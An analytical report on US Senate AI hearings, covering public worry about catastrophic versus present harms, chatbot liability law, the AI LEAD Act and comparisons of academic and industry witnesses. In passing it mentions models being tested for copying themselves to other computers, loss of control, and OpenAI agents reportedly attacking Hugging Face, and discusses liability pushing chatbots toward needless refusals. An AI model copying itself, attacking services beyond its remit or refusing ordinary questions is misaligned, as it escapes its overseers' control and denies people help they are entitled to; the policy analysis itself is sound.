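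People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about extinction. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

Her wording is more careful than that of some supporters. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, used the experiments to declare the distraction claim simply untrue. But Hoes and Gilardi measured worry among the public, not legislators. A committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on hiring software, even if its members worry about both. The participants also read only a few headlines, which is very different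 from being lobbied for years.

Researchers could test the claim in Congress by tracking how much time members spend on each kind of harm and whether questions and bills about present harms become less common after catastrophic risk gets more attention. They would need to account for major events, since a scandal or a cyberattack could change how much attention both kinds of harm get.

In a smaller study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They argued that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action and that concern rose when messages dealt with immediate harms, including lost jobs and mental health problems. The paper is a preprint, and like the Zurich experiments it studied the public rather than members of Congress. If the result holds, campaigners who fear catastrophe and want limits on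 advanced AI might gain more support by starting with the harms that Vallor and Venkatasubramanian described.

### Where the remedies overlap

Both sides asked for independent testing and audits, and for companies to be legally liable when their systems do harm. A law that gave outside experts access to AI systems could help them look for both racial bias and dangerous capabilities. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury made this argument to a House committee in December 2023. She asked for the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, to study bias and discrimination as well as future risks (Chowdhury, 2023). She wanted the government to deal immediately with systems that already violated people's rights.

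An institute that studied both present harms and the risks of advanced models would need different tests for each. An auditor can check whether a hiring program discriminates by comparing its results for different groups of applicants. Finding out whether an advanced model might copy itself to another computer requires specialists to probe the model in a secure setting. A small agency would have to choose how many people to hire for each kind of work.

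Liability also suits some harms better than others. A family that wrongly loses its benefits can receive compensation, and the threat of having to pay it gives agencies and developers a reason to be careful. Compensation is no use after a catastrophe that kills the victims or bankrupts the company, so people who fear one want regulators to act before release. Vallor and Venkatasubramanian also wanted checks before release, but based on how an organisation planned to use a system. Bengio's proposed register would cover models according to their computing power, whatever their use. A law could include both requirements, but usually only the checks would apply to a benefits program, and only the register to an advanced model still inside a laboratory.

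## Law professors on liability for AI

Bengio, Vallor and other academics wanted AI companies to pay for the damage their systems do, but they did not explain how an injured person would win a case. Winning can be difficult under current law, which courts developed mostly for physical products and human mistakes.

### How a claim over a chatbot's advice can fail

Suppose a user of a foraging app photographs a wild mushroom and asks the app's chatbot whether it is safe to eat. The chatbot says yes, the user eats the mushroom, and their liver fails. The user could sue the developer that made the AI model, the company that runs the app (the "deployer"), or both. Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary by state, but the user would probably rely on one or more of the following theories.

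| Theory | What the user must prove | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company had a duty to the user, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | There is no settled standard of care for chatbots, and the evidence about testing is inside the company |
| Product liability for a defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous; in many states, also that a safer and practical design existed | A court may decide that advice is not a product |
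| Product liability for failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a risk it should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the injury | Many chatbots already warn that they make mistakes |
| Consumer protection | The company misled or unfairly treated the user, for example by advertising the app as reliable | Individuals cannot sue under the main federal law, and state laws differ |

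*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) shows why the second theory is uncertain. Two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot resembles both a book and other software, because it is a program that produces text.

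A more recent ruling favoured the plaintiff. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue, and treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning.

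The companies behind the foraging app might also invoke Section 230, but it covers only information that somebody else provided. The chatbot wrote the answer about the mushroom itself, so the protection probably doesn't apply. The developer could reply that its model only rearranges other people's text, but that would be more plausible if the chatbot had quoted a website. The app's terms of use may also cap damages or require the user to go to arbitration instead of court.

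### Hartzog's objection to half measures

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September 2023. The other witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA. Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, argued that most AI policy so far had consisted of "half-measures", which were necessary but not enough to protect people. He discussed four of them.

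Hartzog argued that transparency was not enough, because people who learn that an algorithm rejected them may still have no way to change the result. He supported the kind of notices and explanations that Venkatasubramanian had asked for, but he wanted legal rights to go with them.

He had two concerns about efforts to reduce bias. People disagree about what makes a system fair, and he thought lawmakers should decide rather than companies. He also worried that a system that works equally well on everyone can be more dangerous than a flawed one. For example, a government can track its critics more easily with face recognition that never confuses two people.

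Hartzog thought ethical principles were a poor substitute for law because companies tend to promise not to do things they had no plans to do, and say nothing about doubtful products that make money. He was just as sceptical of giving people more control over their data. After 30 years of privacy law, he wrote, companies still overwhelm people with choices and design screens to get them to click "I agree". Even well-informed individual choices can add up to a bad result for society.

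Senator Hirono said she was not sure what avoiding a "half measure" meant for a technology that people can use for anything. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith replied that everyone could probably agree half measures were not good enough, but he did not commit Microsoft to anything. Hartzog later gave a more useful definition of a half measure as one that creates the illusion that lawmakers have done enough but leaves a harmful business model and its financial incentives in place.

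Hartzog's main example was face recognition. Lawmakers and companies had responded to it with transparency, ethical principles, consent and work on bias, while other companies collected huge numbers of face images from the internet. This is good evidence that weak rules can fail, but it doesn't show that audits fail when a regulator can punish a company for the results. Hartzog accepted that procedures could be useful if they were backed by firm rules.

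### Duties, design rules and bans

Hartzog wanted companies to owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to people who are vulnerable to their AI systems. Lawyers, doctors and trustees already have similar duties. Loyalty means not profiting at the expense of someone who depends on you, care means taking reasonable steps to avoid harming them, and confidentiality means protecting what they tell you. He wanted the duties to be non-negotiable, so a company could not remove them in its terms of use.

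In the mushroom case, the duty of care would matter most. The duty of loyalty would matter more if a companion chatbot detected that a user was lonely and discouraged them from logging off, because more use meant more revenue. The company would have taken advantage of the user's trust even if the user had agreed to the terms and the company had kept their data secret and given accurate warnings.

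Lina Khan and David Pozen had criticised a closely related idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), arguing that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its directors also owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. A statute could partly solve this by putting the duty to users first, since directors may not break the law to increase profits. But a court would still have to decide which ordinary ways of making money are disloyal. Loyalty to users also does little to protect other people, such as those whom a user defrauds with a chatbot's help.

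Hartzog therefore wanted rules on design too. He argued that a design makes some actions easier than others, so he rejected the view that technology is neutral and only its users can be bad. He recommended two existing legal theories. One is defective design, as in the mushroom case. The other makes a company responsible for supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, which might apply to a company that sells a voice-copying tool for impersonating people.

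He thought some uses were too dangerous to allow even with safeguards, and asked Congress to ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, fully automated hiring and firing, and biometric surveillance in public places. He objected to treating AI as inevitable, because lawmakers who start by designing safeguards never ask whether a system should exist.

For other systems, he suggested licensing and requiring companies to prove before release that a product will not harm people. The proof requirement has the same problem as Russell's recall rule, and a maximum failure rate would again be more practical.

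Hartzog also wanted to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more staff, more money and wider powers. The FTC can currently treat a practice as unfair only if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. He wanted to remove the comparison with benefits because he thought it undervalued human wellbeing. Lost privacy is hard to value, but without the comparison the FTC could ban a medical tool that injures a few patients and saves many more.

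Other academics said less about lawsuits. Margaret Hu, the law professor at the Senate hearing on the philosophy of AI in November 2023, focused mainly on AI and the Constitution. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asked the Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 to clarify who is liable for harm from AI.

### The bill to remove Section 230 protection

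According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal said a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, was "based on that feedback", meaning earlier witnesses' view that Section 230 should not apply to AI.

He did not name the witnesses, but he probably meant those at the subcommittee's hearings on 8 March, which was about Section 230, and 16 May, when Marcus testified. The March panel included two law professors, Mary Anne Franks of the University of Miami and Eric Schnapper of the University of Washington, as well as Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Franks has long argued that Section 230 gives companies too little reason to prevent harm because the harm falls on others. Schnapper had just represented the family of a terrorism victim at the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*, where he argued that Section 230 should not protect YouTube's video recommendations.

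Both professors supported limits on Section 230, but their best-known arguments concerned social media. One of the most direct statements about AI came from an industry witness, Altman, who told Senator Lindsey Graham in May that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. Blumenthal's "feedback" therefore seems to have come at least partly from Altman, whose company the bill would expose to lawsuits.

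Hawley introduced the bill, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), in the U.S. Senate on 14 June 2023. It would prevent a service from using Section 230 as a defense against a civil claim or criminal charge if the underlying conduct involved the service's use or provision of generative AI. The service would keep its protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

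Hawley told the July hearing that the bill would guarantee every American the right to defend their interests in court. He overstated its effect, because the bill would only remove one defence. The mushroom eater would still have to prove negligence or a defective product under existing law, and might lose for the same reasons the readers of the encyclopedia did.

The bill might also have covered too much. If a social network used AI to translate a user's defamatory post, a court might decide that the network's conduct "involves" generative AI and remove its protection for the original post as well. Congress could have avoided this by removing protection only for the words or images the AI produced.

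In late 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) reported that opponents included the technology group Chamber of Progress, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The bill never passed the Senate, according to Legilist's *S 1993*, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

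### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a more ambitious bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, on 29 September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court.

The mushroom eater would no longer have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. They could win against the developer by proving any one of the following, along with a sufficiently direct link to their injury:

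- The developer did not take reasonable care with the design. The user would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, such as a chatbot that refuses to identify mushrooms from photographs.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
- The developer made a specific promise about the product and the product did not live up to it.
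- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for this even if it had taken all possible care.

It is unclear whether a user who relied on the last of these would have to show an alternative design, because the rule about alternatives refers to the section on careless design. If not, most users would probably rely on it, since they would have less to prove.

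The company running the app would be liable if it had substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. It might also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Neither company could use its terms to take away the user's rights or dictate where the user sued. The user would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury and its cause. For a child, that period would start at 18.

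Much of this is close to what Hartzog had asked for. The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data and the testing of the model, and its ban on waivers reflects the same distrust of "I agree" buttons. But the bill contains no duty of loyalty and bans no uses of AI, and there is no good evidence that his testimony influenced it. Its findings name no witness, and the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, refers only generally to "academic research and user experience." The sponsors could also have chosen product liability without his testimony, since it is an obvious model for any lawyer.

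The summary puts more emphasis on teenagers who died after using chatbots. On 16 September 2025, less than two weeks before the bill, Garcia and other parents testified to a Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chaired. The witnesses included a psychology professor, Mitch Prinstein of the University of North Carolina, but no law professor.

The AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230, so a company could still try to use it as a defence. The two bills would work better together than separately, since the earlier bill would have removed that defence without creating a new claim. The AI LEAD Act would also leave stronger state protections in place, unlike many proposals for federal AI law. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracker page *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as introduced.

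### Can a victim prove that the AI caused the harm?

In the mushroom case, the advice led directly to the injury. Causation is harder to prove in a suicide, because the person may have had several other problems. A victim may also struggle to show that a safer design would have given a different answer, since nobody can reliably trace a language model's reasoning.

Experts could instead test both designs. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 40 out of 1,000 questions about mushrooms, and the safer version gives 10. The safer version prevents 30 of every 40 dangerous answers, so there is about a 75 per cent chance that it would have prevented the one that injured the claimant. That is enough in a civil case, where a claimant must show that something is more likely than not. If the safer version gave 25 dangerous answers, the chance would be only 37.5 per cent and the claim could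 fail, even though the safer version would have prevented 15 of every 40 injuries.

The AI LEAD Act would help somewhat by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects usually cause. Victims would still need the company's records and access to the version of the model they used. A regulator could require safety improvements without proving that each one would have saved a particular person, which is a good reason to have both regulation and lawsuits.

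### Open models

Senator Jon Ossoff asked Hartzog how anyone could police a dangerous model loaded onto an offline device. Hartzog said there were limits to what governments could know, and warned that trying to track the whole chain of AI would require a level of surveillance "we've never before seen".

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers of open models usually permit and expect modifications, so they might get little protection, although a victim would still have to show that the model was defective when the developer released it.

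The bill's definitions are also so broad that they could cover a student who shares a simple prediction program for free. Congress could exempt small non-commercial projects or reduce the liability of developers who publish thorough safety tests. A complete exemption for open models would be harder to justify, because a company could then avoid liability for a dangerous model by giving it away.

### Would companies stop giving useful answers?

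Companies that fear lawsuits may make their chatbots refuse any question about medicine, law or mushrooms. This would protect the companies but hurt people who have no doctor or lawyer to ask. The R Street Institute's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated* went further and argued that the 2023 bill could stop "the next digital revolution before it starts".

That prediction assumes that Section 230 protects generative AI now, which is doubtful. Companies have released many chatbots despite the uncertainty. Under a standard of reasonable care, a court can also consider what users would lose with a safer design, including useful answers. Strict liability is more likely to cause unnecessary refusals because a company can be liable even if it took reasonable care.

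The Constitution's protection of free speech would also limit some claims. According to its findings, the AI LEAD Act would not affect "expressive speech", but its definition of harm includes damage to reputation and a highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior", both of which a chatbot causes mostly through words. Courts would have to distinguish a faulty design from an opinion someone dislikes, as the judge in Garcia's case began to do.

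### Insurance and very large losses

Liability works well only if the liable company can pay. Most companies rely on insurance, and insurers are wary of AI because they have few past claims to set prices from and one faulty model could injure many people at once. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard policy wording that the data company Verisk writes for US insurers. Under the AI LEAD Act, a small clinic could have to cover the full cost of a bankrupt developer's mistake without insurance.

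Congress could require developers to carry insurance or contribute to a shared fund, as it has for nuclear power since 1957. The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested another approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a system causes a small injury that could easily have been a disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If a developer had taken a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, for example, the expected loss would be $100 million. Companies would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened. But the approach depends on smaller accidents happening first and on courts estimating probabilities that even AI researchers disagree about.

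The AI LEAD Act would also apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, raised concerns about fairness and due process. Companies already had to take reasonable care under state law, so the bill's requirement to do so should not surprise them. It is harder to defend making them pay under a new strict rule for a design they can no longer change.

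## How academic and industry witnesses framed the same questions

At its hearings in May, July and September 2023, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard executives from five companies alongside the professors. All five accepted that AI needed some regulation. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. The executives disagreed about much else, and Altman and Amodei often agreed more with the professors than with Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist.

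The table compares their positions. Senators rarely put the same question to every witness, so some entries come from opening statements.

| Witness | Main danger and timing | Who should check AI systems | Slowing or stopping AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus (New York University) | Unreliable systems now; AGI perhaps 50 years away | A new agency and independent scientists | Signed the 2023 pause letter but called a pause unrealistic |
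| Bengio (Université de Montréal) | Loss of control; human-level AI in a few years to a couple of decades | A new agency, with licences and independent audits | Ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
| Russell (Berkeley) | Loss of control; no date in his spoken statement | A new agency, with licences and outside testing | Recall systems that break the rules |
| Altman (OpenAI) | "Significant harm to the world"; no date | Licences and tests for the most capable models; independent audits | Safety standards rather than a pause |
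| Montgomery (IBM) | Harm from particular uses, such as bias | Companies, through compulsory impact assessments | No need to slam on the brakes |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Large-scale biological attacks within two to three years | Outside testers and government security experts | No release until a model passes safety tests |
| Dally (NVIDIA) | Risks from particular products; uncontrollable AGI is "science fiction" | Existing regulators, with licences for some high-risk uses | The genie is already out of the bottle |
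| Smith (Microsoft) | AI in control of critical infrastructure; no date | An independent agency, with licences | "Safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure |

### How soon, and which danger?

The most specific warning came from a company, Anthropic. Amodei told the July hearing that it had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon isn't on Google or in textbooks, which helps prevent attacks, and that AI tools could already supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. If systems kept improving at the same rate, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years they would supply all of it, enabling many more people to carry out large attacks.

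Amodei was more precise than Bengio because he named one danger, explained how it would arise and gave a date. He had an advantage because his company owned the model and could pay experts to test it. But the senators could not check the study. Amodei gave few details in his spoken statement, and more detail might have helped an attacker. His forecast also assumed that knowledge was the main obstacle, although someone who knows every step still needs materials and laboratory skill.

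The period he gave ended in July 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. This is consistent with the forecast, but it was a precaution based on the company's own judgement. Researchers could test the claim better by giving volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills and letting only some of them use AI.

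Amodei was much less precise about loss of control, on which he was about as vague as Bengio. He told Blumenthal that the risks from truly autonomous systems were further off than the biological ones, but perhaps not by much.

Altman gave no date for any danger, and he named his worst fear only after a second prompt. At the May hearing, Blumenthal quoted him as saying that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, then asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman replied that GPT-4 was a tool that could do tasks rather than whole jobs, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, and said he doubted it was unemployment. Altman then said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world,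 which he thought could happen in many ways.

The executive's answer was still vague, but the committee probably would not have got it without Marcus, who knew enough about the subject to notice the evasion. An academic on the panel can help senators question an executive as well as give them a second opinion.

The witnesses also disagreed about jobs. Montgomery expected AI to change every job, and said IBM had pledged to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus said new technology had always created enough new jobs, but warned that this time it might not. He said nobody knew whether the change would take ten years or a hundred.

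### Who should check AI systems?

Altman's plan was close to what Marcus and Bengio wanted. When Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke licences. Developers would have to meet safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself, and independent experts would audit the results. He also suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

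Altman addressed the worry, which Marcus shared, that costly rules would drive out all but the big companies. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. Small developers would therefore have escaped most of the cost at first, but any that grew large enough to need a licence would have faced rules that their biggest rivals had helped to write.

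Montgomery wanted what she called "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself. It had four parts:

- The strictest rules would apply to the uses that pose the greatest risk to people and society.
- The government would define clearly which uses were high-risk, so that companies knew which rules applied to them.
- Companies would tell people when they were dealing with AI, and let them reach a human being if they preferred.
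- For high-risk uses, companies would have to assess a system's effects, including any bias, and attest that they had done so.

PBS's *Watch live OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* noted that Montgomery disagreed with Altman's and Marcus's proposals in her prepared remarks. Her approach is closer to Venkatasubramanian's, but he wanted independent experts to test AI systems, while she would have let companies assess their own.

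Rules about uses work well for a program with one purpose, such as sorting job applications. They are harder to apply to a chatbot, because one company releases the model and its customers then find thousands of uses for it. If a model could help someone make a weapon, a regulator would want to know before release, when no customer has used it yet.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the September hearing, Smith wanted licences for both advanced models and high-risk uses. He also wanted different duties for companies that develop AI and those that deploy it, and Microsoft did both. He praised the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had just published, which included a licensing regime and an independent oversight body.

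Amodei said he didn't mind whether Congress created a new agency or gave more power to existing ones, so long as it acted quickly. He was more concerned that nobody yet knew how to test AI properly. Developers couldn't easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely, and wide release was what made it dangerous. He warned that if regulators had no good tests, their approval would be a rubber stamp. He therefore asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurement standards, and for a shared national computing resource for researchers. He also wanted rules that regulators could update as they learned, just as aviation rules changed when engineers discovered what made planes crash.

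This 2023 testimony about testing complicated the professors' proposals, because Russell's recall rule and Marcus's safety review both require an examiner who can recognise a dangerous model. Amodei supported recalls too, partly because he expected some models to pass their tests and then prove unsafe.

### Could companies regulate themselves?

None of the five executives asked Congress to rely on voluntary commitments alone. Amodei, like Russell, thought the industry couldn't regulate itself, and said in his opening statement in July that "private action is not enough". Dally announced in September that NVIDIA was endorsing the White House's voluntary commitments, but he also accepted that high-risk services might need licences.

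Industry witnesses trusted companies' own checks more than the professors did. Altman told the May hearing that OpenAI brought in outside experts before each release, and Montgomery recommended that every company set up an AI ethics board, as IBM had. Marcus summed up the big companies' preferred plan as "Trust us". An ethics board may stop a bad product, but the company appoints its members and can overrule or abolish it. Outside experts also lack independence if the company chooses them and decides what they may publish.

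Amodei gave an example of how much the choice of tester matters. Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts for its study, while Blumenthal, questioning him, recalled hearing that another company had basically used graduate students for the same task. Both companies could truthfully have said they had tested their models. Amodei declined to criticise any company by name but agreed that a law should require a very high level of expertise.

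### Could anyone slow AI down?

Dally told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". He said that algorithms were available to everyone and that many tools and models were open-source. He added that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, because foreign developers had alternatives to American computing platforms.

Two other executives had said nearly the opposite. Amodei had told the July hearing that chips and chipmaking equipment were bottlenecks, and his first recommendation was to secure that supply chain. Altman had argued that the limited number of competitive chips and American power over the companies involved could help the United States set international standards.

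Dally was right that nobody can take back an algorithm or model once it is public. But a government might still be able to delay the next very large model, because training one takes huge numbers of advanced chips. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in this question because it was the leading supplier of those chips, and the United States had restricted exports of the best ones to China since October 2022. If limiting access to chips could not delay such models, the restrictions would cost NVIDIA sales without achieving much.

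Dally also argued that people would never lose control of AI. He described AI as a software program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it produces, and concluded that people would always decide how much power to give it. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can give a program more power than it realises. OpenAI, for example, did not choose to let its agents attack Hugging Face.

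Smith was more cautious, and hoped the threats people worried about would remain science fiction, but thought this would take work. He wanted a safety brake on any AI that controlled the electricity grid, the water supply or a fleet of self-driving cars, and compared it to the circuit breaker in a house. This avoids one weakness of Russell's kill switch, because an engineer can cut the connection between an AI system and the grid even if copies of the system are running elsewhere. But the brake would not stop a system that was never meant to control infrastructure from breaking into it.

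Almost nobody argued for a pause. Altman told the May hearing that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay. In July, Blumenthal said a pause was not going to happen because companies were in a gold rush. Leach points out that Bengio and Russell had both signed the letter calling for a pause, yet neither disagreed with Blumenthal. He moved straight on to a question about foreign competitors, but he later invited closing comments, and Bengio used his to argue for a single agency.

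Hartzog was the only academic witness to reject the idea that AI was inevitable. Compulsory testing could slow companies down even if no one called it a pause. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to hold back any new model that failed testing until the company fixed it.

### Leach's three shared ideas

Leach examined about 15 hours of testimony from the subcommittee's six AI hearings to see whether the industry had shaped how senators understood AI. She argues that each of the three shared ideas she identified makes strict regulation harder to defend.

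The promise of tremendous benefits makes present harms seem worth accepting. If nobody can stop AI, a law to stop it would be pointless. She calls the third idea "AI nationalism", which includes the belief that American companies must stay ahead of China. Her examples include Montgomery's warning against hindering innovation and a later warning to senators, from a witness at a deepfake-detection company, against copying Chinese regulation.

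Leach coded the transcripts by labeling passages, most of them about three lines long and none longer than six. The memos she wrote while coding all addressed what shared understandings of AI came up in the hearings. Interpretive research like this can show how an argument works and what it leaves out, and Leach does this well when she describes how senators dropped the caveats from what witnesses told them. For example, Altman said OpenAI hoped to build tools that might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

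Senators also simplified warnings, as Blumenthal did in July with the witnesses' forecasts of superhuman AI, although Leach doesn't discuss this. They may simplify whatever they hear, regardless of which side that helps.

She reports no counts, so her study can't show how common the three ideas were. She also set out to find understandings that drew on existing visions of technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest, so finding them is not surprising. She doesn't report a second coder, and another researcher might have grouped the same passages differently.

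Her two witness totals differ, which also makes it hard to check how much of the testimony came from industry. In her text, she writes that industry supplied ten of 16 participants, but in her appendix she gives all 21 witnesses the labels shown in the table.

| Label in the appendix | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only, in a current post | 8 | 38% |
| Any link to the technology industry, past or present | 13 | 62% |
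| Any link to academia | 7 | 33% |
| Academia only | 3 | 14% |

Marcus, Bengio and Toner each had links to both academia and industry. Leach labelled three witnesses as purely academic: Russell, Hartzog and Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York. She writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, which is fair only if Bengio and former employees such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, count as industry witnesses. At the first three hearings, four of the nine witnesses were professors.

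The order of events causes a bigger problem. Leach argues that senators took up ideas from industry witnesses, but some of her senators spoke first. Senator Booker said in May 2023 that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, four months before Dally used the same image. Durbin called AI's potential "enormous" before any witness had spoken at the first hearing. For AI nationalism, Leach quotes Dally on preserving the American lead and then Senator Coons on the Chinese system, as if Coons had followed him. But Coons spoke at the first hearing and Dally testified only at the third, though Leach places his remark at the first.

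The industry may still have influenced the senators. Altman talked about democratic values and American leadership in his May opening statement, and Blumenthal mentioned that Altman and Montgomery had already met senators privately. Senators could also have picked up these ideas from the news or from each other.

Some academics shared the industry witnesses' views that AI would be economically important and that a pause was impractical, but used them to argue for more regulation. Russell told Senator Hawley that AI would probably end up producing most of the country's economic output, and he thought a technology of that size obviously needed its own agency. Marcus called a pause unrealistic. The two groups differed most clearly over nationalism. Bengio wanted to agree on safety rules with China, and Russell thought Americans had slightly overstated the Chinese threat, whereas Altman, Amodei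 and Dally all stressed keeping the American lead.

### Counting topics and tracing arguments

Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) announced a study that covered more hearings than Leach's, with 28 in 2023 alone. The study used a topic model, a program that typically finds groups of words that often appear together and estimates how much of a text belongs to each group. It found that Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were far more likely to bring up discrimination, misinformation and labour.

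Ruth Whittaker, who wrote the study, also said that Congress had begun the year talking about a new federal agency and ended it with a "risk-based, sectoral approach", meaning separate rules for specific harms. Montgomery had asked for something close to this. Chamber of Progress calls itself a technology industry coalition and has corporate partners, although it says they have no vote or veto over its positions. Those partners would probably prefer sectoral rules to a licensing agency, so the group had an interest in reporting this trend.

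The trend may be real, but it was not universal. Blumenthal and Hawley were still proposing licences and an oversight body in September, and witnesses called for a federal AI agency in November. Topic models are also poor at detecting what a speaker wants, since "we need a licensing agency" and "a licensing agency would be a disaster" contain nearly the same words. The announcement compares the topics raised by each party and at different times of year, but not those raised by professors and executives.

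In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people give for their views, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast rather than testimony. The podcast's guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to break each argument into premises and sort these into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two human coders checked the results for 30 speakers.

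They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The two conclusions were inconsistent in 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs, compared with only 37 per cent for AI's effect on jobs. Disagreements about existential risk came mostly from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both considered human extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could currently do, but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

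The study compares optimists with pessimists and adjusts for the speaker's profession among other factors, so it can't show whether professors and executives reason differently. But its categories are useful for understanding disagreements at the hearings. Amodei and Dally presumably both wanted people to keep control of AI, but they disagreed about whether people could lose it. Evidence can help resolve that kind of dispute. Montgomery and Venkatasubramanian's disagreement over who should test a system is partly about how far to trust companies, and would be harder to resolve with an experiment.

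### How to compare the witnesses fairly

None of these studies has coded every AI hearing by type of witness while hiding the speakers' identities from the coders. A coder who expects executives to play down danger may read the same sentence differently if it comes from Altman rather than Bengio.

Researchers could start with the written statements from all AI hearings in both chambers since 2023, which depend less on lawmakers' questions than spoken answers do. They would remove names, employers and identifying phrases such as "our model Claude". Two or more coders would then record which danger each passage describes, how soon the witness expects it, what evidence the witness offers and who the witness thinks should check AI systems.

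The coders' agreement would show whether the categories were clear. Simple percentages can mislead because two people will sometimes agree by chance, so Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the share of passages on which the coders agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). As an invented example, suppose each coder labels 30 per cent of passages as warnings of catastrophe and they agree on 85 per cent of all passages. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 per cent, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.64. Many researchers would consider that reasonable but not excellent.

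The coders should also guess whether each passage came from a professor or a company. If they are usually right, removing the names has not worked, and the results should be treated with more caution. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to classify former company employees and people like Marcus, who belonged to both groups. They should compare witnesses at the same hearing where possible, since a hearing on election deepfakes will produce different testimony from one on biological weapons, and give each witness equal weight so that one long statement doesn't dominate the results.

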